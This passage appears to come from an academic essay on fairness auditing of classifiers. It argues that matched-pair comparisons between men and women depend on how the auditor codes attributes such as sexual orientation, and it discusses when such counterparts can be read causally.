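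The pairs are harder to defend, because they depend on a judgement about who is similar to whom. In the example above, the employer fires 5% of men and 5% of women. If the data record which sex each person is attracted to, the closest matching pairs the five gay men with straight women and five straight men with the gay women, so five decisions flip in each direction. If the data record whether each person is gay, the closest matching pairs gay men with gay women, and no decisions flip. By choosing how to code this column, the auditor chooses between the majority's comparison and the dissent's.

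The objection applies fully when an auditor reads a counterpart as the person someone would have been. Black and colleagues avoid it by not claiming a causal link. The theorem of De Lara and colleagues supports such a reading in some cases, but it assumes that a causal model exists and that changing a person's sex within it makes sense. Without those assumptions, an auditor can still report that the classifier accepts a woman and rejects the man matched with her, and state the coding and cost function that produced the match.
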